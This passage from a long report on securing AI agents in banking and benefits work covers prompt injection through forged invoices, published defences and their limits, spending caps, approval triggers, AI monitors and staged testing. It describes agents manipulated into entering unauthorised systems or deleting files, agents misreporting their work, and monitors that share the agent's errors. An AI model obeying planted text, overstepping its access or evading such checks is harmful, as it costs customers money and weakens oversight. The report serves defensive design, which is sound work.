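The symbol ∩ means the overlap, so a right counts only if it appears in all three sets. The employee who wants to erase the logs is refused because that right is missing from the first set. In the benefits case, summarising a letter requires reading only that letter. The planted text can still spoil the summary, but the agent has no permission to open another file.

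The same rule should apply at every handover. If the summarising agent passes work to a translation agent, the translation agent should receive at most the right to read the letter. NIST points to an emerging specification called Transaction Tokens, which would carry this information along a chain of people and agents so that rights shrink at each step.

This protects a user's unrelated rights, but not the right that the task requires. The repair agent must be able to prepare a change of account, so an attacker can use a forged invoice to exploit a right that the agent legitimately holds.

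### Untrusted text, private data and the power to pay

In June 2025 the software developer Simon Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send information out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction that gets it to look up a secret and send it to them. In *Agents Rule of Two*, published that October, Meta widened the third element to include changing records. It advised that an agent should have no more than two of the three in one session unless a person supervises it.

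The repair agent has all three. It reads invoices that outsiders wrote, sees customers' accounts and releases money. Removing any one would block the attack but make the agent less useful. Without the invoice, it can't find the supplier's new account. Without access to the accounts, it can't check whether the builder has already paid. If it can't release payments, a clerk has to release 2,000 a day.

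The bank can instead divide the work. One model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the account number and the supplier's name in a fixed format. Ordinary code rejects any account number that contains characters that aren't permitted. A second agent, which never sees the invoice, checks the customer's records and prepares the payment. The account number therefore can't carry the grey line about skipping the name check to the second agent. A name is harder to restrict, so the bank should send it straight to the name-checking service without showing it to the second agent.

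Dividing one agent into several achieves little if they exchange free text, because the first agent's written summary may repeat a planted instruction. IMDA notes that specialised agents let an organisation set separate permissions for each, and the six cyber agencies add that the organisation should strictly control what passes between them.

### What the published defences guarantee, and what they cost

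The simplest defences are a filter that looks for planted instructions and extra training that teaches the model to ignore them. Either can reduce successful attacks but can't rule them out. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of attempts succeeded, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. A bank should expect fraudsters to adapt too, because there is money to steal.

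A stronger approach is to assume that the planted text will fool the model and to limit what the agent can do next. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes six designs that do this. In the strictest, the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. In another, it must fix its plan before it reads any outside text. All six follow the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

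CaMeL, from Debenedetti and colleagues' *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is among the most fully developed. It would handle the closed-account payment in this way:

1. A first model sees only the bank's instruction and writes a short program: find the invoice, extract the account number, check the name, release the payment.
2. A second model, with no tools, reads the invoice and returns the account number.
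3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels the number as having come from a customer's attachment.
4. Before releasing the money, the software checks the label against the bank's policy. If the policy requires a clerk's approval for any account number from an attachment, the payment waits.

The grey line can't remove the name check, because the program containing the check existed before any model read the invoice. This holds even if the second model is completely fooled, as long as the surrounding software works and the policy is correct.

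The guarantee doesn't cover whether the invoice is genuine. If a fraudster sends a well-made forgery with no hidden instruction, the second model will correctly extract the fraudster's account number. Only the policy at step 4 can stop the payment, and only if the clerk confirms the account with the supplier by some route other than the forged message. The design also can't stop planted text from corrupting a summary that a person reads and believes.

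CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on a standard test, against 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. It also used nearly three times as much text on a typical task, which makes it slower and more expensive. If the fictional bank lost the same seven percentage points, clerks would have to handle another 140 repairs a day. The test covered office work, travel and simple banking with 2025 models, so the bank's loss could be quite different. The greater burden may be the work of writing and maintaining a policy for every tool.

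These designs also restrict an agent's ability to decide what to do next from what it has just read, which is what makes it useful for payment repairs. The restriction seems worth accepting for the repair agent because return codes come in a limited list, so the bank can write most of the branches in advance and send the remaining cases to clerks.

### Limits on amount, rate and running total

Every control described so far can fail, so the bank also needs to limit how much money the agent can move if one does. The payment system should enforce the limit by adding up what the agent has sent. The agent must not have permission to change the limit, and nothing the model writes should affect the count.

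Account changes are the obvious place to start. The agent prepares 10 an hour, at an average of $20,000, so they normally total $200,000 an hour. A clerk must approve each one, but clerks can approve in error. Suppose the bank sets a cap of $300,000 an hour on payments to changed accounts, equal to 15 average payments. If a fault redirected every repair and the approvals failed as well, the agent would send $4 million an hour to the wrong accounts without the cap. With it, the most the bank can lose is:

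loss ≤ $300,000 × hours until someone stops the agent

Two hours would cost up to $600,000 instead of $8 million.

The cap interferes slightly with normal work. If account changes arrive at random and all are for $20,000, more than 15 will arrive in about one of every 20 hours. On average, about one payment a day would go over the cap and wait for a senior clerk. A cap of exactly $200,000 would hold up 12 or 13 a day. The looser cap is better because staff who see a dozen false alarms every day will soon raise the limit or stop reading the alerts. Real payments vary in size, so the bank should test the cap on its past records first.

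The hourly cap also needs to apply to any 60-minute period. If it resets on the hour, the agent could send $300,000 at 9:59 and another $300,000 at 10:00. A separate daily cap of $2.5 million, 25% above the normal daily total, would stop the agent from sending $3 million by running at the hourly limit all day.

Even so, the hourly cap misses a good deal:

| What goes wrong | What the hourly cap allows | What could limit it |
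|---|---|---|
| The agent picks the wrong account for every change, at the normal pace | $200,000 an hour | Confirming new accounts with the supplier |
| One wrong payment of $290,000 | All of it | A limit on each payment |
| Many small payments to one thief | Up to $300,000 an hour | A running total for each receiving account |
| The agent pays unchanged accounts twice | Up to $3.8 million an hour | A check for duplicates; a cap on all releases |
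| Five copies of the agent, each with its own cap | Up to $1.5 million an hour | One cap shared by all copies |
| The agent opens customers' messages without a reason | No limit | A cap on the number of records opened |

The first row is the most worrying. A cap limits how fast money can leave, so it doesn't stop a mistake that looks like normal activity. The bank could still lose $20 million in two weeks without reaching the cap. The cap protects against sudden failures, but the bank also needs checks that find slow ones.

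A benefits office would need to limit how many households an agent can affect, as well as how much money. Wrongly stopping 50 payments of $300 might not exceed a dollar limit, since the total is only $15,000, but it could leave 50 families short of rent. A limit of, say, five stopped awards an hour would be more useful. It could also apply to recommendations to stop awards, so that a supervisor reviews a sudden run of them before caseworkers start to act on them.

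### How current guidance compares

The six cyber agencies, NIST and Singapore agree on most of the access design, but differ in how settled their advice is and how much they would let an agent do.

| | Six cyber agencies | NIST | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Joint guidance, May 2026 | Draft concept paper, February 2026, and a later blog post | Version 1.5 of a framework, May 2026 |
| Identity | Own keys for each agent; a register; refusal of anything unlisted | Own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates the agent | Identity management, so that actions are traceable |
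| Permissions | Least privilege, expiring with the task and checked at each request | Narrow, short-lived access based on existing standards | Limits on tools and systems; read access apart from write access |
| Consequential actions | Human approval first; agents for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only | Approval useful, but too many requests make people click without thinking | Approval at critical points, such as payments above a set amount |

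NIST's work is the least finished. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues consists mostly of questions and a list of standards that might apply, such as OAuth, which lets one program give another limited access without sharing a password. None of its three suggested uses involves payments or casework, and it leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources. The blog post *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. The NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, has published a summary of the comments and is still inviting more, according to its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. A bank may wait a long time for the centre's step-by-step guide, but the standards that the blog post recommends already exist.

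Singapore's framework is more practical about payments. IMDA assumes some agents will make them and asks where a person should step in. It also warns about agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing, because they can do whatever a person could do at that screen. A bank that gave its repair agent this access would lose most of the separation shown in the token table above. Mondaq's *Singapore's Framework for Agentic AI Systems* notes that the framework's first version, from January, already called for least privilege.

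The cyber agencies are much stricter. They advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which, read literally, would rule out the repair agent, because it reads customers' messages and sends their money. The advice makes more sense as a starting position that an institution relaxes only when it has evidence from its own agent, since the same guidance explains how to control high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never took them. US bank examiners are less absolute. The National Law Review reports that the OCC's framework identifies excessive permissions as a danger in agents that can execute transactions, but does not rule such agents out.

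The agencies also suggest looking for a solution that doesn't need an agent, a step banks could easily overlook. At the fictional bank, a better payment form would prevent many of the missing postcodes, and a fixed rule could correct others. If that removed 1,500 of the 2,000 daily repairs, the agent would handle about $10 million a day instead of $40 million. It would still handle the 100 account changes, which are the most dangerous part of the job.

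## Setting the points at which a person must approve

A spending cap still lets through a wrong payment of ordinary size. Someone has to review the payment to stop it before the money leaves, so the bank must decide which cases are worth a person's time.

### The cost of checking everything

Suppose a clerk at the fictional bank needs six minutes to review a repair. Reviewing all of them would take 200 hours a day:

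2,000 × 6 minutes = 12,000 minutes = 200 hours

Reviewing everything the agent does in a day would take 25 people a full day and cost $10,000 at $50 an hour. The agent saves only about $8,300 a day in clerks' time, so the bank would do better to switch it off than to review everything. Reviewing only the 100 account changes takes 10 hours and costs $500.

But if clerks review only the account changes, nobody checks the other 1,900 payments, worth $38 million a day. If the day's 24 or so failed repairs are spread evenly, only about one is an account change, and the other 23 go out unreviewed. Most of those would do little harm, but some might pay a supplier twice.

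Ten hours is also an underestimate. In six minutes a clerk can read the file but not phone the supplier, the check most likely to expose a well-forged invoice. If each call adds ten minutes, the 100 reviews take nearly 27 hours. Account changes arrive at about ten an hour throughout the agent's ten-hour day, so the bank would need at least three clerks on duty, and a fourth for busy periods.

### Choosing the triggers

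An approval trigger is a condition that makes the agent stop and wait for a person. The fictional bank might use these, with each case counted once:

| Trigger | Rule | Cases a day | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New recipient | The receiving account differs from the one the customer gave | 100 | A wrong payment to an unchanged account |
| Amount | The payment exceeds $100,000 | 40 | A thief who asks for $99,000 |
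| Irreversible step | The release may pay the same invoice twice | 20 | A duplicate with a different reference |
| Unusual case | The return code is rare, or the agent has made more than 25 tool calls | 20 | A familiar code that has changed its meaning |
| Low confidence | The agent reports doubt or conflicting evidence | 10 | A confident mistake |

Irreversibility is too broad to be the only test for which steps need approval. Every released payment is hard to get back, so a rule that covered all irreversible steps would send all 2,000 repairs to a clerk. Irreversibility is more useful for deciding when to ask for approval. The clerk should approve a payment just before the agent releases the money, when the account and amount are final. If she approves the agent's plan at the start, the agent may later read something that changes the plan.

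Low confidence is the weakest trigger for approval because it depends on the model's own judgement. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) found that models of the time usually put their confidence between 80% and 100%, even when they were wrong. The systems in the Colorado benefits study also mostly gave a decision when essential facts were missing. The agent should therefore be able to add a case to the clerks' queue when it is unsure, but no case should be removed because the agent is confident.

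The triggers catch 190 cases. The bank can add 30 chosen at random from the rest. These extra checks would stop few individual errors, but they would help the bank notice a day when many repairs go wrong. If a fault made 10% of the unreviewed repairs fail, 30 random checks would find at least one failure 96% of the time. All 220 reviews take 22 hours, and calls to suppliers add about 17 hours, so the work needs five people instead of 25.

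A rough calculation helps to set the thresholds. A review is worth its cost if:

chance of an error × chance the reviewer catches it × loss prevented > cost of the review

A review that takes a clerk six minutes costs $5. Suppose that 1.2% of the agent's repairs are wrong and that clerks catch 70% of the errors in the repairs they review. Reviewing a $20,000 account change then prevents an average loss of $168. If a wrong postcode causes only a $50 delay, reviewing the correction prevents an average loss of 42 cents, which is less than the review costs.

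A benefits office using this formula has to count harm to families as part of the loss, as well as its own money, because a family could lose its home over a stopped $300 payment. If the office counted only the money, reviewing the decision to stop that payment would prevent an average loss of $2.52 at the same error rates, which would not seem to justify six minutes of a caseworker's time.

### What the Financial Stability Board changed between June and October

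International guidance has moved towards explicit triggers for human approval. The FSB published a draft of 12 practices for financial firms on 10 June 2026 and the final text on 15 October. In June it warned that agents could stray from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to intervene quickly, according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). This risk is a reason to require approval before an agent acts instead of relying on staff to monitor it.

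The FSB's draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) already contained much of the necessary detail. It listed steps for firms whose agents handle customers' money, including approval by one or two people for transactions above a value chosen by the firm. It also suggested keeping agents out of payment systems and having a person carry out each payment. At the fictional bank, staff would then have to release 2,000 payments a day by hand.

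The final text puts more weight on approval, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek news report, says the amount of oversight still depends on the same factors as in June.

| | June draft | October final text |
|---|---|---|
| How much oversight | Depends on the use's importance and risk, and on the AI's autonomy, complexity and explainability | The same factors, with more intensive human oversight "critical" in higher-risk uses |
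| When an agent needs approval | At "appropriate checkpoints", such as high-risk actions or steps outside its scope | When it meets clear triggers that the firm has set according to risk |
| How to think of agents | As "synthetic employees", under adapted staff controls | As systems that don't reason like people and may interpret goals unexpectedly |

The FSB said it strengthened its advice on agents because of feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks agents pose. The practices remain voluntary, as DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) notes. When the FSB (2026) announced the draft, it said it had not designed the practices to address the recent risks from the most advanced models, although some of the practices would help.

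The new wording suggests why "synthetic employees" was dropped. Banks control their staff partly through assumptions about people. A manager who has watched a clerk handle 500 repairs well can reasonably expect her to handle the next one sensibly, even if it is slightly unusual. The clerk knows without being told that clearing the queue doesn't justify inventing an account number, and she doesn't want to be dismissed. She is also unlikely to enter systems without authorisation or delete data files because of an instruction in a document. None of this is safe to assume about an agent. DIGIT describes a test at a large life insurer in which people manipulated agents into trying to enter systems they weren't authorised to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

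An agent can also change faster than any employee. Its actions and capabilities may shift when it gains a tool or receives a new prompt, according to the final text, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). After such a change, the agent's earlier good record is weak evidence of how it will behave. A bank that relaxed its approval triggers after a good performance review would therefore be treating the agent too much like a human employee. BNY's practice of giving each digital employee a human manager is still sensible, because somebody has to answer for the agent.

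### What a reviewer needs

Approval achieves little if the person giving it has no real chance of finding a mistake. The FSB draft calls oversight meaningful when people have enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". US bank examiners may apply a similar test under the OCC's framework.

For an account change, the clerk should see the old and new account numbers side by side, the invoice itself, and the result of the name check. She also needs the supplier's phone number from the bank's earlier records, since a forged invoice will show the forger's number. The agent's summary cannot replace these, because if the agent has misread the invoice, its summary will repeat the error. The screen could hide the agent's explanation until she has looked at the documents.

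The person who approves has to know what a forged invoice looks like and what each return code means. The draft recommends training people for the stage of work they oversee, and assigning staff who didn't help build a system to monitor it once it is live.

Whether reviewers have the time and authority to refuse a request depends on how the bank treats refusals. If the bank sets a target of 100 approvals a day, it gives clerks a reason not to find problems. The draft suggests performance measures that reward the quality of a reviewer's decisions. A refusal shouldn't need a manager's consent, and if nobody answers a request, the payment should wait. In a benefits office, by contrast, a claimant's existing payments should continue until a caseworker approves a proposed cut.

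### Two mistakes at Citigroup

Two expensive errors at Citigroup show how approvals and warnings fail even when a bank has plenty of both. Neither involved AI.

On 11 August 2020, Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. Instead it sent them about $894 million, repaying the entire loan with its own money. According to Judge Jesse Furman's February 2021 ruling, the bank's software required staff to enter the interest as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and then to divert the principal to an internal account. Staff filled in only one of the three boxes needed to divert it.

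Citibank required one person to enter such a payment, a second to check it and a third to approve it. Two contractors in India and a manager in Delaware all believed that ticking one box was enough. The software warned that funds would leave the bank without giving the amount, but the interest was supposed to be sent anyway.

A routine check found the error the next day. Some lenders returned the money, but a group of investment managers kept about $500 million, and Furman ruled that they could keep it. An appeals court reversed his decision in September 2022, and the bank then recovered the money, more than two years after sending it.

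The three people who approved the payment had the same misunderstanding, so they provided much less protection than three independent checks. A fourth person with the same training would probably have approved it too. A message on the screen that $894 million was about to leave the bank would have been harder to miss.

The other error happened at Citigroup's London trading business on 2 May 2022. A trader who wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million typed 58 million into the field for the number of units, which created an order worth $444 billion. The FCA and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority gave the details when they fined the business in May 2024.

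A Citigroup trader's screen displayed 711 warnings in a single pop-up box, with only the first 18 lines visible. The trader could dismiss the box without scrolling through the rest, and did. Controls that nobody could override stopped $255 billion of the order, but the bank had no such control to reject the whole order. The remaining $189 billion went to a program that sold shares in portions through the day, which gave the trader time to notice and cancel. By then the program had sold $1.4 billion of shares. The bank's monitoring staff had been too slow to escalate the alerts. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades and paid £61.6 million in fines.

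For the repair agent, these cases favour using few warnings, each clearly showing the amount and destination. They also favour a limit above which the payment system blocks a payment even if a clerk approves it. Exceeding the limit would require approval from a different team, preferably one that calculated the correct amount itself before seeing the agent's figure.

### Experiments on over-trust

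People tend to accept advice from a machine even when they have the knowledge to reject it. Researchers call this automation bias, and recent experiments have found it in people who use language models.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles across three experiments and let them consult an AI assistant whose answers the researchers had secretly set to be right or wrong. In the first experiment, people with the assistant were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when its answers were right, and 15 points less accurate when they were wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors. Paying for correct answers and giving feedback improved performance but didn't remove the effect.

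Training doesn't reliably stop people from following wrong advice from AI. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases and advice from ChatGPT to 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who received only sound advice.

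The design of the review task also affects how well people catch errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions. Some had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error, and this made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A bank that requires a paragraph of reasons for each refusal but only a click for each approval may therefore discourage refusals.

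None of these studies tested clerks who approve payments, and the trial with doctors was small. A clerk who sees the same agent every day might learn its weaknesses, or might stop checking its work because it is nearly always right. The second possibility is worrying because of a 2005 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for tools in images resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The agent's mistakes are about as rare as the tools in the second case, since about 1.2% of its repairs are wrong.

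In its draft, the FSB tells firms to investigate staff who always approve an agent's recommendations. A high approval rate isn't enough to identify them, because a reviewer who made no mistakes would still approve 98.8% of randomly chosen repairs. The bank can learn more by adding ten deliberately wrong repairs to the queue each day, all blocked from sending money. This takes an extra hour of clerks' time. After 20 working days the bank would have 200 results, and if clerks had caught 140, it would know that they miss about 30% of that kind of error. The planted cases also make errors more common, which may keep reviewers more alert.

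### Whether software should monitor agents in place of people

If people are slow, expensive and too trusting, institutions may be tempted to have software monitor the agent instead. A person who spent ten seconds on each tool call the repair agent makes in a day would need 67 hours.

The FSB largely accepted this argument in its draft. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the FSB recognised that people can't follow every decision as agents spread, since one agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps. It allowed AI to do some of the monitoring, though the firm and its staff remain accountable. The trade association GFMA (2026), which represents large banks and other financial firms, asked the FSB not to imply that every use needs human oversight. It argued that for low-risk uses, automated controls, alerts and comparisons with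 other models may work better than manual steps that add nothing. GFMA's members would save money by dropping those steps, but the 42 cents gained from checking a postcode supports their point.

Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 93% of the permission requests they saw. The company built an AI monitor to decide many of these requests instead. In its tests, the monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The monitor is useful but far from complete protection, and the figures come from the company that sells the product. At the same error rate, the repair agent would trigger 96 false alarms a day, and clerks would need almost as long to review them as to review the account changes.

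The more serious objection is that the monitor may make the same mistakes as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers. The errors that models shared in *Bank-World* fit this pattern. GFMA itself names correlated failures of models during market stress as a risk to examine.

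Suppose a monitor caught 83% of the repair agent's mistakes. If its errors were independent of the agent's, about four of the 24 bad repairs would get past it each day. If half of the 24 came from a weakness that both models shared, the monitor would miss those 12 and two of the other 12, letting 14 through. Its reports would look reassuring in both cases, because they wouldn't include the bad repairs it missed.

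Human reviewers can also all make the same mistake, as the three people at Citibank did. A second checker helps most when it uses different information or a different method. Ordinary code that compares two account numbers won't misread them as a language model might, so it should do every check that the bank can write as a rule. An AI monitor should see the original records and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's monitor doesn't see the agent's own explanations, so that they can't sway it toward approval.

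Used this way, a monitor seems clearly worthwhile for the 1,900 repairs that no clerk would otherwise read, since even a mediocre one would catch some errors. It is a poor replacement for the clerk on the 100 account changes, because a good forgery could deceive both models, while a phone call to the supplier would expose it.

People can also keep control of a fast system by approving its rules instead of its individual actions. The Asian Banker describes a large bank, one of the FSB's case studies, whose systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. An agent proposes new detection rules, and the bank's analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. The bank's fraud losses fell by over 20% in the first half of its 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier, though other changes may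 have contributed.

The fictional bank could do the same with a new return code. A specialist would approve one rule for handling it, and ordinary code would then apply that rule to every matching payment. She would need far longer than six minutes to review the rule, because a mistake in it could affect hundreds of payments before anyone looked at it again.

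## Testing an agent before release and after each change

The fictional bank based its approval triggers on a guess that 1.2% of its agent's repairs go wrong. It can measure the actual rate only by letting the agent attempt repairs, preferably where mistakes do little harm. It can start with copies of old cases and not let the agent send real money until the fourth of five stages.

### Five stages of release

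The numbers below are illustrative. An agent that returns to an earlier stage also repeats the stages after it, though the bank may shorten them if the change was small.

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed to move on | Events that return the agent to this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Repairs copies of 3,000 finished cases in a test system | Fewer failures than clerks on the same cases; no attempt at a forbidden action | A new model version; rewritten instructions; an error nobody can explain |
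| Hostile inputs | Repairs cases in which testers have planted instructions or forged documents | The payment system blocks every forbidden action, even when the text fools the model | A new tool; a new source of outside text |
| Beside staff | Proposes a repair for each live case but can't change or send anything | Four weeks with fewer errors than the clerks and no unexplained cluster | A new return code or type of payment |
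| Limited release | Makes 100 minor corrections a day, on payments of up to $5,000 | 20 working days with no money sent wrongly; a successful drill in halting the agent | A higher limit or wider authority; a wrong payment whose cause staff have fixed |
| Full release | Works through the whole queue, within its caps and approval triggers | Random checks that keep the failure rate below the bank's limit | None |

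For the first stage, the bank should leave out of the test set any case that staff used to write the agent's instructions, because the agent could pass it by copying the example. The set needs some payments with no valid destination, where the right answer is to stop. Graders should check the final records instead of the agent's closing note, since agents sometimes report work they haven't done. Some tests should also include system failures. For example, if the name-checking service doesn't respond, the agent must not treat that as a match.

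In the second stage, the testers should know how the defences work and adapt their attacks to them, as a thief would. These tests should include the clerk who phones the supplier, because software may miss a good forgery.

During the third stage, 20 clerks still do all 2,000 daily repairs, and they don't see the agent's proposals. If the clerks get 2% wrong and the agent 1.2%, mostly on different cases, they will disagree about 64 times a day. A specialist who spends six minutes on each disagreement needs more than six hours a day. She should also check some cases where the two agree, because both may be wrong. This stage is expensive, and it can't show the consequences of the agent's own actions, such as whether a payment it released would have bounced again.

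The bank can answer that question with the limited release. Even if the agent misdirected all 100 payments in a day, the bank would lose at most $500,000, compared with $40 million at full volume. It could then move to 500 repairs a day, then 1,000, before handing over the whole queue. A benefits office could begin with small increases in awards, provided it promises not to reclaim any overpayments from the trial.

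### The error rate of Michigan's fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency could easily have found out that its automated system, MiDAS, was accusing innocent people of fraud. MiDAS, which the agency switched on in October 2013, compared claimants' reports with employers' records and sent a questionnaire to anyone whose records conflicted. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used. If someone didn't reply in time, the system could record fraud without any employee looking at the case. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefit, plus interest.

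The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone and concluded that 93% were wrong. A fuller review of 40,195 such findings in 2017 found an error rate of 85%. If the agency had picked ten of these at random and investigated them properly, it would probably have found eight or nine false accusations.

The same review covered 22,589 findings in which staff played some part, and 44% of those were also wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the difference in error rates doesn't measure how much the staff helped. But the 44% error rate shows why an institution shouldn't treat its employees' past decisions as the correct answers. A test that scored MiDAS by its agreement with staff could have counted a shared mistake as a success. Fraud requires intent, which a mismatch between two records or an unanswered questionnaire doesn't establish.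 The graders therefore needed evidence that was missing from many of the files.

### What TSB left untested

Even with staff, contractors and a long testing programme, the British bank TSB released a system that failed on its first day. Over one weekend in April 2018, it moved the accounts of almost all its 5.2 million customers from computers run by its former owner, Lloyds, to a new system built by SABIS, a sister company. The data arrived intact, but many customers couldn't log in or make payments, and some saw other people's accounts. TSB didn't return to normal service until December.

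The law firm Slaughter and May, which TSB hired to investigate, reported in 2019 that load tests had covered only one of the two data centres that would run the system. The centres should have been identical but weren't. The firm also criticised the decision to move nearly all customers at once.

TSB put its costs for 2018 at £330 million and paid customers £32.7 million in redress. In December 2022, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) together fined the bank £48.65 million. In April 2023, the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised its supplier adequately.

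Moving a small group first would have protected most customers, but it might not have revealed the fault, because a system can work well under light use and fail under a full load. The repair agent could have the same problem. The name-checking service answers every query quickly at 100 repairs a day, but at 2,000 it may slow down or refuse requests, leaving the agent with gaps in its information that it never faced in the limited release. The bank should therefore also test the copy under a full load, on equipment set up exactly like the live system.

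### The chance of succeeding every time

Suppliers usually report an agent's average score, such as success in 90% of attempts. That average does not show whether an agent that handled a case correctly once would do so again.

Yao and colleagues proposed a stricter measure in *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k of its attempts at a task, written pass^k. If the agent succeeds at one task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, then:

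pass^k = p^k

The score for a whole test is the average of p^k over the tasks. Three agents with the same average can therefore get very different results:

| Agent's success rate on each task | One attempt | All of 4 attempts | All of 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 66% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the rest | 90% | 70% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

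The third agent is the easiest to use safely because its failures all come from one kind of task, which the bank can identify and give to clerks. With the first agent, any case can fail, and staff can't predict which one will. In the *Bank-World* tests, Grok 4.7 was more like the first agent on tasks with a simulated colleague. It could complete most of them, but not reliably.

Testers don't know p, so they estimate pass^k from repeated runs. If the agent succeeded in c of n runs, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure:

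estimated pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose the agent repairs a test payment correctly in seven of eight runs, and the bank wants to estimate the chance that four attempts would all succeed. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs, and C(7, 4) = 35 of them exclude the failed run, so the estimate is 35/70, or 50%.

The bank repairs each real payment only once, but it repairs many similar ones. Suppose it makes 100 account changes a day, and each has a 98.8% chance of going right, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 go right is 0.988^100, or about 30%, so at least one would go wrong on most days.

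### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the agent repairs all 3,000 past cases without a failure. The bank can't conclude that the failure rate is zero, because an agent that fails occasionally may have been lucky. If the true rate is f and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − f)^n. The largest f that would still produce a clean run at least 5% of the time is roughly 3 divided by n, which statisticians call the rule of three:

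f < 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%, with 95% confidence

At 2,000 repairs a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means two failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 clean tests aren't enough to show that. The bank would need 60,000 clean tests to bring the upper limit down to one failure every ten days, which is as many repairs as the agent makes in 30 days.

The limit is weaker for repairs that change the receiving account, which are the cases that matter most. They make up only 5% of repairs, so an ordinary mix of 3,000 cases contains about 150 of them. By the same rule, if all 150 are handled correctly, the failure rate could still be as high as 2%, or two payments a day sent to a wrong account. The bank should therefore test far more account changes than an ordinary mix contains. If it tested 3,000 of them and found no failures, the limit would fall to one wrong payment every ten days.

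A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 0.16%, or three failures a day. If developers fix the fault and rerun the same cases, a clean result proves little, because they have adjusted the agent to those cases. New cases help only if the team doesn't keep drawing new sets until the agent passes one. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 new cases without a failure, and a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten such sets.

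The rule of three depends on conditions that tests of agents often break:

- **The cases may not be independent.** If testers made the 3,000 cases by changing names and amounts in 30 old ones, the evidence is closer to 30 trials, and the limit is about 10%.
- **Failures may come in whole days.** If the agent fails on all 2,000 repairs whenever a return code changes its meaning, the unit that counts is the day. Ruling out one such day in 84 takes about 250 clean working days.
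- **The live cases may differ from the tests.** A clean record on last year's payments says nothing about a payment type introduced last week.
- **An attacker doesn't choose at random.** A thief who finds one invoice that works can send it repeatedly, so the bank can't turn its hostile tests into a failure rate.
- **The graders may miss failures.** If they notice only 70% of errors, a clean result allows a rate of 0.14%, or almost three failures a day.

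An agent's overall failure rate can look acceptable even when the agent often fails for a small group. Suppose that 4% of a benefits office's claimants have irregular pay and that the agent gets a quarter of their cases wrong. Those errors add only one percentage point to the overall failure rate. The office needs enough test cases from each group to measure that group's failure rate.

### When a supplier updates the model

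All of this evidence applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. A supplier can replace the language model overnight without changing the agent's name, instructions or permissions, and the 3,000 clean tests would then apply to a system the bank no longer uses. According to Steptoe, the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or an outside company can change its behaviour.

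The bank first has to know when the agent has been updated. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) reports that the OCC's guide raises the question of whether suppliers must warn banks before changing how their AI works. The bank should get a written promise of such warnings and, where the supplier allows it, stay on one version of the model. It can also run the same small set of test cases every morning. If the agent takes 20 steps on a case that used to take 12, something has probably changed, even if the answer is still right.

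A small set of test cases can help a bank notice a change but not measure it well. Suppose an update doubles the failure rate from 1.2% to 2.4%. In 200 cases, the bank would expect about two failures before the update and five after, a difference that chance could easily produce. In 3,000 cases, it would expect 36 and 72, a difference that chance would be unlikely to produce.

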